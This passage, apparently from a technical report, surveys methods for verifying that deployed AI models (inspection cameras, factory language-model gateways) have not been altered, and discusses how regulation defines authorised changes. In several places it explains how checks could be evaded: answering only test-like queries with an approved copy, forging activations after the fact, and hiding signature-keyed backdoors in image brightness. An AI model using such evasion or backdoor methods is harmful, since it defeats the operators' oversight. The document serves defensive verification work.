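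In *Integrity Verification Framework for User-Subscribed AI Models on the Edge Platform*, Oyeniyi, Roy and Sen (2025) propose that edge servers use a blockchain to verify the AI models users subscribe to. The blockchain is based on proof of authority, in which a set of approved servers confirms new entries. They simulated the framework with five datasets and six kinds of machine-learning model, including simple ones such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. It withstood false information as long as fewer than half the servers were compromised, and it had a success rate of 84.7% in tests of fault tolerance. These simulations give little indication of how it would perform on a fleet of cameras. Like any shared ledger, it also depends on honest reports of what each device is running.

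A different approach looks for devices that behave unlike the rest of their group. *Swarm-Net* (Kohli, Kohli and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network on the working memory of connected microcontrollers to detect altered firmware without a copy of the original. On data from physical groups of four and six devices, the network caught all the altered firmware and accepted 99.96% of the genuine samples. At that rate, it would raise about four false alarms each time it checked 10,000 healthy cameras. It was tested on firmware, and a small edit to a model's weights might leave much fainter traces.

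### Checking a sample

The company could save effort by checking a random sample of cameras each night. If 10 of its 10,000 cameras have been altered and it checks 500, each altered camera has a 95% chance of being left out. The chance that all ten are left out is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the company has about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

To raise that to 95%, the company needs a sample of n cameras such that

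(1 − n/10,000)¹⁰ = 0.05

which gives about 2,600. The number depends heavily on how many cameras are altered. If a faulty conversion had damaged 200 of them, a sample of 150 would be enough. If an intruder had altered just one, the company would have to check 9,500.

Finding one altered camera takes far fewer checks than finding all of them. A sample of 2,600 contains, on average, only 2.6 of the ten altered cameras. To have a 95% chance of catching all ten, the company would have to check about 9,950 cameras, so it might as well check every one. Sampling can show that a full check is needed, but it can't reliably identify every camera that needs repair.

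Asokan and colleagues suggest sampling for very large fleets. They calculate that checking about 9% of a fleet of more than 100,000 devices gives a result accurate to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence. In a fleet of 100,000, however, that margin is 1,000 devices. If 30 devices were altered, the sample would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

Repeating the sample helps if the alterations persist. If the company draws a fresh random sample of 500 cameras each night, its chance of having found at least one of the ten altered cameras passes 95% on the sixth night. If it instead works through a secret, shuffled list, it reaches every camera within 20 nights. In either case, it must not replace a camera that doesn't reply with one that does. Otherwise, an attacker could keep altered cameras out of every sample by blocking their replies.

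### Reading a mixed picture

Twenty days into the rollout, the cameras will be running different versions, which engineers call *version skew*. To interpret it, the company needs two rules set in advance. The permitted set is a table of approved hashes for each chip, with an end date for each approval. The deadline is the maximum age allowed for a camera's latest evidence. A camera passes if its evidence is recent enough and its hash is currently permitted for its chip.

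The deadline should run from when the measurement is taken, not when the evidence arrives. Otherwise an attacker could hold back a healthy report and deliver it after altering the camera.

With version 7 permitted until day 30, the company's records might look like this:

| Latest evidence on day 20 | Cameras | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8, within the deadline | 7,400 | Accept |
| Version 7, within the deadline | 2,150 | Accept until day 30 |
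| Some other hash | 12 | Investigate now |
| Approved version, silent since, deadline not yet reached | 390 | Accept for now and watch |
| Silent past the deadline | 48 | Stop relying on the camera |

Some of the 12 cameras with a different hash may have adapted to their production line with permission, and a hash alone can't distinguish that from tampering. Some could also be running an approved file meant for a different chip.

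The totals don't show whether a camera has gone back to an older version. A camera that reported version 8 last week and version 7 today appears in the second row, although a rollback attack may have put it there. The company can detect this only if it keeps a history for each camera, which is another reason to collect a list and not just a count.

### Whether silence should count as failure

SEDA treats a silent device as compromised because it isn't working properly, whether or not it has been compromised. This is the safe choice if the verifier only wants to know whether the whole fleet can be trusted. It also means an attacker gains nothing by discarding bad reports, which Ahmadi and colleagues list as a standard attack.

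If an attacker had altered ten of the inspection company's cameras and silenced them, they would be 10 of the 438 silent cameras in the table, or about 2%. If the company failed every silent camera, it would take 428 healthy ones out of service. Passing them all would be worse, because the attacker could then hide any altered camera by cutting its connection.

A device that doesn't respond is better recorded as "unknown" than as healthy or unhealthy, as PADS, one of the 40 protocols, does. The company can then set a deadline for each site, such as one day for a well-connected factory and 35 days for a remote plant. If a camera hasn't responded by its deadline, the parts it would have checked go to a human inspector, so production can continue while someone finds out what is wrong with the camera.

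Some protocols use much shorter deadlines to detect physical tampering. They assume that an attacker has to take a device offline for a certain time to open it, so they treat any longer absence as a sign of attack. This could work for a wired camera that normally responds every minute. At a plant that loses its connection for weeks, the local gateway would have to monitor the devices for absences.

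Seeing which cameras stop answering also helps the company decide where to look first. If one camera stops while the other 39 in its factory keep answering, someone should inspect it that day. If all 40 stop at once, a network fault is more likely, but an attacker could also make all 40 stop, so the deadline still applies.

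## Testing a model by its behaviour

Attestation needs protected hardware, and some older cameras have none. A customer who licenses a model from another firm may have no right to read its weights. In both cases, a verifier can still give the device inputs and study its responses, usually by comparing them with those of a trusted copy of the approved model on a machine the verifier controls.

For a defect detector, the company could send each camera a set of test photographs and compare the scores with those of version 8. The most useful photographs are close to the point where the model switches from one label to another, because a small change in the weights is most likely to flip the label there. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) describes an earlier method, AID, that generates such inputs. But different chips running the same unaltered model also disagree most often on these inputs, so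 the company would need a separate list of expected answers for each of its three chips.

Most recent research on behavioural testing concerns language models, which are harder to test because they generate words partly at random. Suppose each factory has a gateway whose language model writes the shift reports. How well the company can check that model depends on how much information the gateway exposes.

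### Output samples alone

Two honest copies of a language model will write different reports from the same prompt, so a verifier that sees only text has to compare patterns across many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution:

1. The verifier sends the same prompts to the reference model and the gateway, several times each.
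2. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. It adds the average count for pairs of reference answers to the average for pairs of gateway answers, then subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs.
4. It repeats the calculation many times with both sets of answers drawn from the reference model, to learn how large the result can get by chance.

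Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two gateway answers also agree at 20, and a reference answer and a gateway answer agree at 17. The result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. Two copies of the same model should give about 0. The verifier raises an alarm if 6 is larger than 95% of the results it got by chance.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected additional training in more than half of the trials after only 42 steps on computer code, although its prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

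*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from the same test. The test's probability of detecting quantised copies of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. The paper also reports large differences between honest copies of one model running on different software. An operator would therefore have to measure the test's power on its own model before relying on the test.

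Another test takes much less computation because it needs only one-word answers. Language models are biased when they pick random numbers, and the bias differs between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The full test has ten such questions in four languages, and its score is the average distance between the device's answer patterns and the reference's.

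Across 165 models, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%. At that setting, it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. Using only eight of the 40 combinations of question and language, which takes about 120 one-word answers, raised the rate to 10.6%.

Bruckner's test did worse when the reference came from a different provider. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.971 with a reference from the same mix of providers and 0.880 with one from elsewhere. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen impostor gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine model, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The reference also goes out of date whenever the model is updated.

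Anyone who controls the gateway can defeat both tests by keeping a copy of the approved model and using it only to answer questions that look like tests. Bruckner proposed rewording the questions each time so that they blend in with ordinary use, but left it to later work to check whether the fingerprint survives rewording. Rewording would not help much on a gateway that only writes shift reports, because a request for a random colour would stand out however it was worded.

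### Tokens chosen with a shared random seed

A computer's random choices usually come from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. A verifier that knows the seed can repeat the choices, so two unaltered copies of a model should write almost the same text. Karvonen and colleagues use this in their Token-DiFR method.

The language model gives each possible next token i a number ℓᵢ, called a logit, which is higher for more likely tokens. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, a setting that controls how varied the text is. It then picks the token with the highest total:

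zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

To check a report, the verifier feeds the finished text into its trusted copy, which computes the logits for every position in one pass. It generates the same noise from the seed and works out which token it would have picked itself. If the gateway wrote token t and the verifier would have picked token v, the score for that position is

δ = z_v − z_t

where both totals come from the verifier's own calculation. Suppose the totals are 3.35 for "crack", 3.30 for "scratch" and 1.35 for "stain". If the gateway wrote "crack", the score is 0. If it wrote "scratch", the score is 0.05, which a rounding difference could explain. A score of 2.00 for "stain" is much harder to explain. The method caps the score so that one strange token cannot dominate the result.

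The null hypothesis is that the gateway followed its specification and any discrepancies come only from benign numerical noise. One token rarely gives enough evidence to decide, so the verifier averages the scores over a batch of tokens and rejects the null hypothesis if the average S exceeds a threshold τ.

To set τ, the verifier runs the approved model on trusted machines of every type that it accepts, computes S for many batches and pools the results. Setting τ to the value that only 1% of these honest batches exceed should produce false alarms on about 1% of honest batches. The choice of which results to pool therefore determines how much variation counts as benign. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues left out a common software library because its honest outputs differed from the reference about as much as those of a copy of the model with some of its working memory quantised.

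They report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest device and the verifier, although their detailed results range from 95% to 100%, depending on the model and set-up. Copies quantised to 4 bits still matched on 92–93% of tokens, so the test needs many tokens to tell them from honest devices. On the hardest of the three models tested, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC of 0.9993. When only thresholds with fewer than 1% false alarms are counted, the AUC falls to 0.977 with 300 tokens but returns to 1 with about 1,000. If a shift report has 200 tokens, the company would need two to five reports from each gateway.

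Smaller changes were harder to detect, especially when the pool contained more than one type of chip. For the hardest model, honest runs on an Nvidia H200 with the same set-up as the verifier, also an H200, matched it on nearly every token, but honest runs on an older A100 matched on only 97%. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on an H200 left 99% of tokens unchanged, so a threshold loose enough to accept the honest A100s also accepted the altered H200. With the two chips pooled, the test did no better than chance at a false-alarm rate below 1%, even with 10,000 tokens. When the verifier and the device had the same chip and software, a few thousand tokens were enough. The inspection company should therefore set a separate threshold for each type of chip.

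Token-DiFR needs the weights of the approved model, which the company has, and a gateway that accepts or records a seed. If the gateway always picks the most likely token, the verifier does not need a seed. But if the company tests only in that mode, an intruder could behave correctly in that mode and cheat the rest of the time.

### The model's internal numbers

A device can reveal more by sending some of its activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. Altering the model changes these slightly even when the chosen token stays the same, so a few tokens provide a lot of evidence.

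*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects small values more. A compact encoding fits each record into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. One check counts how many of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size, and fails the device if more than 38 do. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 such mismatches, while runs with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67.

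Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected changed models, prompts and precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms, but Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's threshold fails to detect quantisation. The findings are compatible because the 100% figure covers only one change of precision, between 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the margin for 8-bit numbers is small and that slight additional training is harder to detect.

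The weakness seems to lie more in the threshold than in the recorded values. TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, so it has to be loose enough for the noisiest one. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on the same kind of record, and it detected 4-bit quantisation from a handful of tokens.

Their own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations differently. The device and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which reduces thousands of activations to a few numbers. The score is the distance between Pa and Pb, where a is the device's list of activations and b is the verifier's. These random projections roughly preserve distances, so activations that were far apart usually remain so. Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999, and it sent 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

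Neither method shows that the model chose the text. A gateway could write any report, run it through the approved model afterwards, and send genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a cloud provider gains little from this, because it would still have to run the expensive model it was trying to avoid. That argument doesn't apply to the factory, because an intruder who wants to keep a type of defect out of the reports would be willing to run both models if the gateway is fast enough.

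### Power consumption

A chip's power consumption depends partly on the numbers it is processing, so altered weights change the current it draws. Paul and Zuzak's method, Michscan, uses this to check small models on microcontrollers without reading the weights or relying on any report from the device.

The researchers put a resistor in the power supply of an STM32 microcontroller and measured the voltage across it. Before deployment, when they knew the model was sound, they recorded 500 runs on one fixed input. They kept only a narrow band of frequencies around 225 kilohertz, where the model's calculations showed most clearly. They used one recording as the template and calculated how closely each of the other 499 correlated with it. To check the device later, they recorded five more runs on the same input and tested whether these matched the template as well as the 499 had.

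Michscan made no mistakes in 1,600 trials with four models, 1,200 of them on an altered model and 400 on an unaltered one. The alterations included backdoors and changes to just four parameters. In a separate test with one of the models, it also detected single flipped bits, which a comparison of outputs could easily miss.

With three recordings instead of five, though, the method was nearly useless. It caught between 9% and 27% of the four-parameter changes and wrongly flagged between 26% and 77% of the unaltered models. The jump to a perfect score with two more recordings is surprisingly abrupt, and the result needs repeating on other hardware. The 400 trials on unaltered models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare enough for a fleet. If the trials were independent, an actual false-alarm rate as high as 0.75% could plausibly have produced none. In a fleet of 10,000 cameras,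 that rate would mean 75 false alarms per check.

The method suits a simple sensor with a fixed model much better than it suits the cameras. Each device needs its own template, and a new one after every change to the model. The company would have to make 5 million recordings in a controlled setting for version 8, and another 5 million for version 8.1. A camera allowed to adjust its own weights would need a new template after each adjustment. Paul and Zuzak also assume a device that runs one program at a time, whereas a camera with an operating system and a network connection runs many at once.

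### Moving the tests from servers to edge devices

Apart from Michscan, these methods have mostly been tried on servers. Karvonen and colleagues used data-centre chips, and Ong and colleagues used a data-centre chip and a desktop graphics card. Gao and colleagues audited commercial online services, as did Bruckner. Several things would change on the company's hardware.

The server experiments often test whether someone has replaced a 16-bit model with a cheaper 4-bit copy. On a gateway, the 4-bit copy may be the approved version, so the verifier has to distinguish it from an altered 4-bit copy. Success rates for detecting quantisation are weak evidence of how well a test can do this. The trusted copy must also be the converted file, running on the same type of chip with the same software, or the test will mostly measure the effects of the conversion.

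Some cameras might be easier to test than a server. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran an 8-bit classifier on four small boards and got identical outputs on all of them. For a model like that, the company could require an exact match and would not need a statistical threshold.

Getting the inputs to the verifier is harder. A gateway's prompt and report take up a few kilobytes, but a camera's photograph might take up 500. To recheck 100 photographs from every camera, the company would then have to move 500 gigabytes. It could instead send the same test photographs to every camera and collect only the scores, but an intruder would soon learn to recognise the photographs.

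A safer approach is to check ordinary work after the fact. The line controller keeps the result it received for each part, and the company later requests a few randomly chosen photographs from the camera. The company runs them through version 8 and compares the answers with the stored results. Because the company chooses the parts afterwards, a tampered camera can't behave correctly only on those that will be checked. This still relies on the camera to return the photographs it actually took, so a second camera would have to photograph some of the parts independently.

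### Backdoors that testing does not find

A test can reveal only the behaviour that its inputs bring out. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model it called PoisonGPT. It took GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and used a technique for editing individual facts to make it say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. On a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

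Someone who asked about the Moon landing would have noticed the error, but nobody can ask about every fact. Comparing the file's hash with that of EleutherAI's original would have exposed the edit.

Attackers can also make a trigger that is practically impossible to find by testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this using digital signatures. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If so, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. For the inspection cameras, the attacker could hide the signature in tiny variations in the brightness of a photograph.

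A tester with access to both models could compare them on billions of photographs and see no difference, because finding one would amount to forging a signature. This backdoor is much harder to detect than the ink-mark backdoor, which a tester could discover by luck.

The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, an assumption most of modern computer security also relies on, and that the tester sees only the model's outputs. Someone who can read the altered model might notice the part that checks signatures, and measuring power use might reveal the extra calculation.

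The same paper also shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from a tester who can read the weights and the training data. This result covers only certain simple kinds of model, such as networks with one hidden layer of random weights, and depends on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. It rules out any general method that finds every backdoor by inspecting the finished model, but it doesn't prove that an attacker could hide one this well in an ordinary defect detector.

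A hash would expose such a backdoor only if someone planted it after release.

### How many alarms are false

Even if a test catches nearly all altered cameras, many of its alarms can be false because altered cameras are rare. Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 cameras have been altered, and the test detects 99% of altered cameras and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy ones. On average, it would flag about 10 altered cameras and 10 healthy ones, so about half of its alarms would be false.

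- Correct alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.001 = 9.99

About half of the 20 alarms are false. The share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 100 | 91% |
| 5% | 9.9 | 500 | 98% |

The middle row uses the rate at which Karvonen and colleagues judged their methods, and the last row uses the rate Gao and colleagues chose. Both rates are reasonable for auditing a few online services. A company checking a fleet would need a stricter threshold, and would then have to collect more data from each device to keep detecting the altered ones.

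Repeating the test may not weed out false alarms, because errors on the same device often have a lasting cause, such as a slightly different driver. If errors were independent, each of the 10 wrongly flagged cameras would have only a 0.1% chance of failing again, but errors with a lasting cause recur, as the disagreements between Michelson and colleagues' two machines did. A second check should therefore work differently from the first. For example, a technician could connect directly to a flagged camera, copy the stored model and compare its hash.

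### Faults that look like attacks

A device can set off an alarm because it really does behave differently, even though no attacker is involved. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug in the service that runs its Claude models. Karvonen and colleagues say the bug kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. The service sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters or wrote code with obvious syntax errors.

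A saboteur who had tampered with the software that picks tokens could have caused the same symptoms. A hash of the weights would have revealed neither problem. Token-DiFR is designed to catch such problems, and it detected simulated bugs that affected only 1% of tokens in some of the models. But its score measures only how far the output is from the specification, not the cause of the difference.

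Karvonen and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they tested five public services offering a Llama model. Two of the services that differed from the reference used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. Paul and Zuzak also acknowledge that a failing component or a change in the environment could trigger Michscan.

When a camera fails a test, the company should preserve its files and settings before reinstalling anything. If every file matches the release, the cause may be a dirty lens, a failing chip or an intruder who altered only the copy of the model in memory. If the weights differ, someone has to find out what changed them and whether the company had authorised the change.

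## What makes a change authorised

A change to a model is authorised if someone with the right to make it did so by an approved procedure and within approved limits. This doesn't depend on whether the change is good. A company that finds unexpected weights on a camera can test the camera's behaviour for harm, but it needs records of who did what to establish whether the change was authorised.

### Authorised changes can do harm

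All four combinations could occur in the inspection company's fleet.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | The company releases version 8.1, which finds the cracks that version 8 missed | The company signs and releases a model after an attacker has poisoned its training photographs |
| **Unauthorised** | A technician corrects a brightness setting that made one camera reject good parts, without asking anyone | An intruder edits the weights on one camera so that it passes any part with an ink mark |

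Each case needs a different response. The poisoned release has a faultless record, so reinstalling the approved files would put the backdoor back, and the company has to withdraw the release from every camera. On the technician's camera, reinstalling the approved files would bring back the fault he fixed. The company would do better to test his correction, adopt it if it works, and then find out how he was able to make it without approval.

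The poisoned release also shows that a model's history can include both authorised and unauthorised steps. Whoever slipped the photographs into the training data had no permission to do so, but the people who later signed the release had permission to sign it. A valid signature doesn't prove authorisation, because anyone with a stolen signing key can produce one.

Authorised changes can also do harm without an attacker. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another monitors patients afterwards, raising the alarm sooner for those with a high risk score. The maker of the risk system retrains it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarm system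 was never validated on them, so it may perform worse although it hasn't been changed.

### Why the weights cannot show permission

The case for keeping records rests on a short argument:

1. Whether a change is authorised depends on who made it, by what procedure and under what permission.
2. The same final weights can result from a change that had permission and from one that did not.
3. A verifier who sees only the final weights therefore cannot always tell whether the change was authorised, and needs a record of the change as well.

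Suppose camera A is authorised to adapt its model to its production line and camera B is not. After A adapts, an intruder copies A's weights to B. The two weight files are now identical bit for bit, but only A's change was authorised. Any test that depends only on the weights will give the same result for both cameras, and that result will be wrong for one of them. A more sensitive test would not help, because the files do not differ.

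One objection to the first premise is that a company can define permission by the result, so that any file on its approved list is authorised, however it reached the camera. A signed manifest does roughly this, and it works well for a model that never changes. But the list records decisions that people made, and the verifier can't derive those from the weights. The definition also misses break-ins that the company would want to know about. For example, an intruder could install the genuine version 8.1 a week early and leave the camera in an approved state.

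Defining an authorised change by the file it produces works less well for a camera that learns, because nobody can list every file the camera might legitimately produce. The company could instead approve a range, such as any weights within a certain distance of version 8.1 that pass a test. But an intruder's edit within that range would then count as authorised, though the company surely did not mean to allow it.

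The second premise holds even though two independent changes to a camera model's millions of weights would almost never produce the same weights by chance. The attacker can instead copy a file, as in the example, or run the company's own adaptation program on photographs he has chosen. In the second case, the program could have produced the same weights in legitimate use if the same photographs had come from the production line.

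A particular backdoor might still need weights that no honest adaptation would produce, and a verifier who knew the limits of honest adaptation could then detect it. The best reply to the argument is therefore that some changes are so far outside any permitted range that the weights alone are enough to reject them. If the camera may adjust only its last layer and its first layer has changed, the company can reject the file without asking who changed it.

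This reply is correct, but it works in one direction only. Let R be the set of all weights that some authorised change could produce:

- If w is outside R, the change was not authorised.
- If w is inside R, the change may or may not have been authorised.

The test is more useful when R is smaller. For a fixed model, R contains one file for each type of chip, so the test catches every alteration to the stored file. For a camera that is allowed to retrain all its layers, R is enormous and the test rejects very little. An intruder can make any change that the company allows its cameras to make and still pass the test.

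A verifier can't reject a change from the weights alone, because it also has to know the baseline and the current limits. The weights and a written permission can be enough to reject a change, but accepting one also requires evidence of how it was made.

Legislators and regulators have had to specify which changes to a product are permitted after sale. The EU's AI Act, the US rules for medical devices and a United Nations regulation on vehicle software each do this differently.

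### The EU AI Act: changes planned in advance

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and safety components of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements.

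The inspection cameras would probably not count as high-risk. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a system used only for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Act's approach to change is still a useful guide for the company, and it would bind the maker of a medical scanner that contains a similar detector.

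As Schnurr sets out, Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. A system changed in this way needs a new conformity assessment.

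Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that keep learning after sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The description must cover the changes, their effect on performance, and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, according to the Commission's *Annex 4* page.

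The scanner's maker might write a plan that lets each device adjust its last layer to the hospital's own images, provided that it still finds at least 95% of a fixed set of tumours. A scanner that found 96% of them would be within the plan if it had adjusted only its last layer, but not if it had retrained all its layers.

In many cases the provider approves its own plan. In seven of Annex III's eight areas, the provider carries out the assessment internally. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and products covered by Annex I follow the procedure for their own sector. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan saves them from repeating it, but it also makes R larger, and a plan that allowed almost any change would make tampering very hard to distinguish from learning.

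It is also unclear whether some ordinary changes count as substantial. In one of Schnurr's examples, an employer uses the vendor's settings page to change how recruitment software weighs its criteria and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same, just as changing a camera's rejection threshold might. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions. Schnurr suggests that they list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing guidance on medical software does. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in what counts as substantial.

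Whether a change is a "substantial modification" under the Act is a separate question from whether it is authorised. The term determines whether a system needs a new assessment, and the Act allows substantial modifications if someone takes responsibility for them. Under Article 25, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, and the original provider must then supply documentation and technical access. A technician's unapproved change could break his employer's rules even if it is too minor to count as substantial.

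Article 15 covers tampering. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This wording fits an intruder better than the technician, who works for the customer and may have used an ordinary settings menu. Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. Article 15 also requires the makers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become part of later inputs.

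The dates on which these rules apply differ:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definitions, including substantial modification (Article 3) | 2 February 2025 |
| Conformity assessment, including the rule on planned learning (Article 43) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements, including Article 15, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same requirements for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

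The rule on planned learning therefore already applies, but the requirements that the assessment has to check do not. Systems on the market before the high-risk requirements take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amending law extends this exemption to further units of the same type and model, so a manufacturer can keep selling an unchanged design without a new assessment. Public authorities' systems have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

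### The FDA: a plan that the regulator approves

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices may go on sale. A manufacturer normally has to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for a model that its maker wants to retrain regularly. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

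The FDA describes what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it shows what reviewers expect. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. They must keep the device within its intended use.
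- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance, and a retrained model that fails them does not go out.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes might affect one another.

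Comparing changes in combination matters because two changes that each pass alone can cause problems together. For example, retraining a detector on images from a new scanner might slightly lower all its scores. If a higher alarm threshold were approved separately, the detector would then miss more cases than it would with either change alone.

Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also state whether software will make each change automatically or people will take part, and whether the change will be the same on every device or vary, for instance to suit a particular hospital. The framework therefore allows devices to differ, but the manufacturer has to justify the differences before any device goes on sale.

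Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by telling them how to move the probe and judging image quality. The FDA's 2021 action plan for AI in medical software noted that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan to cover future modifications. Congress had not yet given the FDA explicit power to approve such plans.

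A plan of this kind specifies who may change the model, how, and within what limits, which is much of what a verifier needs under the argument about weights. It does not show that a particular hospital's device kept to the plan. Evidence of that has to come from the manufacturer's own quality records, and an intruder who alters one device will not record the change there.

### UN Regulation 156: knowing which software each vehicle has

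UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates in road vehicles. National authorities approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it, and a later update could change the brakes or steering that they approved. The regulation therefore requires the manufacturer to have a *software update management system*, a set of documented procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority inspects the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

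For each update, the manufacturer has to work out which vehicles should receive it, whether it is compatible with their current configuration, and whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release the update under its own procedures.

The regulation also introduces the RXSWIN, an identifier for the set of software relevant to one approved system, such as the steering. The manufacturer keeps a register that lists, for every RXSWIN, the software versions before and after each update, with data such as hashes for checking that the files are intact. An inspector can read the identifier through the vehicle's diagnostic port and look up what should be installed. If the vehicle does not store RXSWINs, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority instead.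 The vehicle must protect the RXSWINs or software versions it holds against unauthorised modification. Altered software could still report the correct identifier, so the inspector may also need to compare the files with the register or use attestation.

The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, which seems broad enough to include a model's weights. But it defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. A car that slowly adjusts its own lane-keeping model receives no package or new version number, and its weights would stop matching the hashes in the register. The regulation has no clear procedure for that kind of change, though a manufacturer could avoid the problem by collecting data from its cars, retraining the model centrally and sending every car the same new version.

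### What the company can borrow

The regimes differ most in who approves a change and in how much freedom they leave to an individual device.

| | EU AI Act | FDA plan | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The provider for most Annex III uses, otherwise often an outside assessor | The FDA, before the device goes on sale | A vehicle authority approves the procedures and the vehicle type, and the manufacturer clears updates that don't affect the approval |
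| What the record contains | Planned changes, expected performance, and measures to keep the system compliant | Specific changes, test methods, pass marks, and risks | Versions and hashes before and after each update, and the vehicles it is for |
| Can each device change on its own? | Yes, within the documented plan | Yes, if the approved plan covers automatic changes that differ between devices | No clear route, since the rules assume that updates arrive as packages |

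A written permission for the inspection cameras could combine the FDA's limits and pass marks with the vehicle register's record of the state before and after each change. It might read as follows:

- **Who may change the model:** the company's signed adaptation program, running on the camera.
- **Starting point:** version 8.1, in the file for that camera's chip.
- **Limits:** only the last layer may change, and no weight in it by more than 5%.
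- **Data:** photographs from the camera's own line, taken in the past seven days.
- **Test:** the adapted model must find at least 98 of 100 cracks in a reference set, or the camera returns to version 8.1.
- **Record:** the hashes before and after, the time, the test score and the number of the permission.
- **Expiry:** 90 days.

The company can check the limits from the file if it can obtain the camera's weights. The file doesn't show who made the change or which photographs the program used, so the record of those has to come from a part of the camera that an intruder can't control. Cryptographic proofs can also cover some of these conditions.

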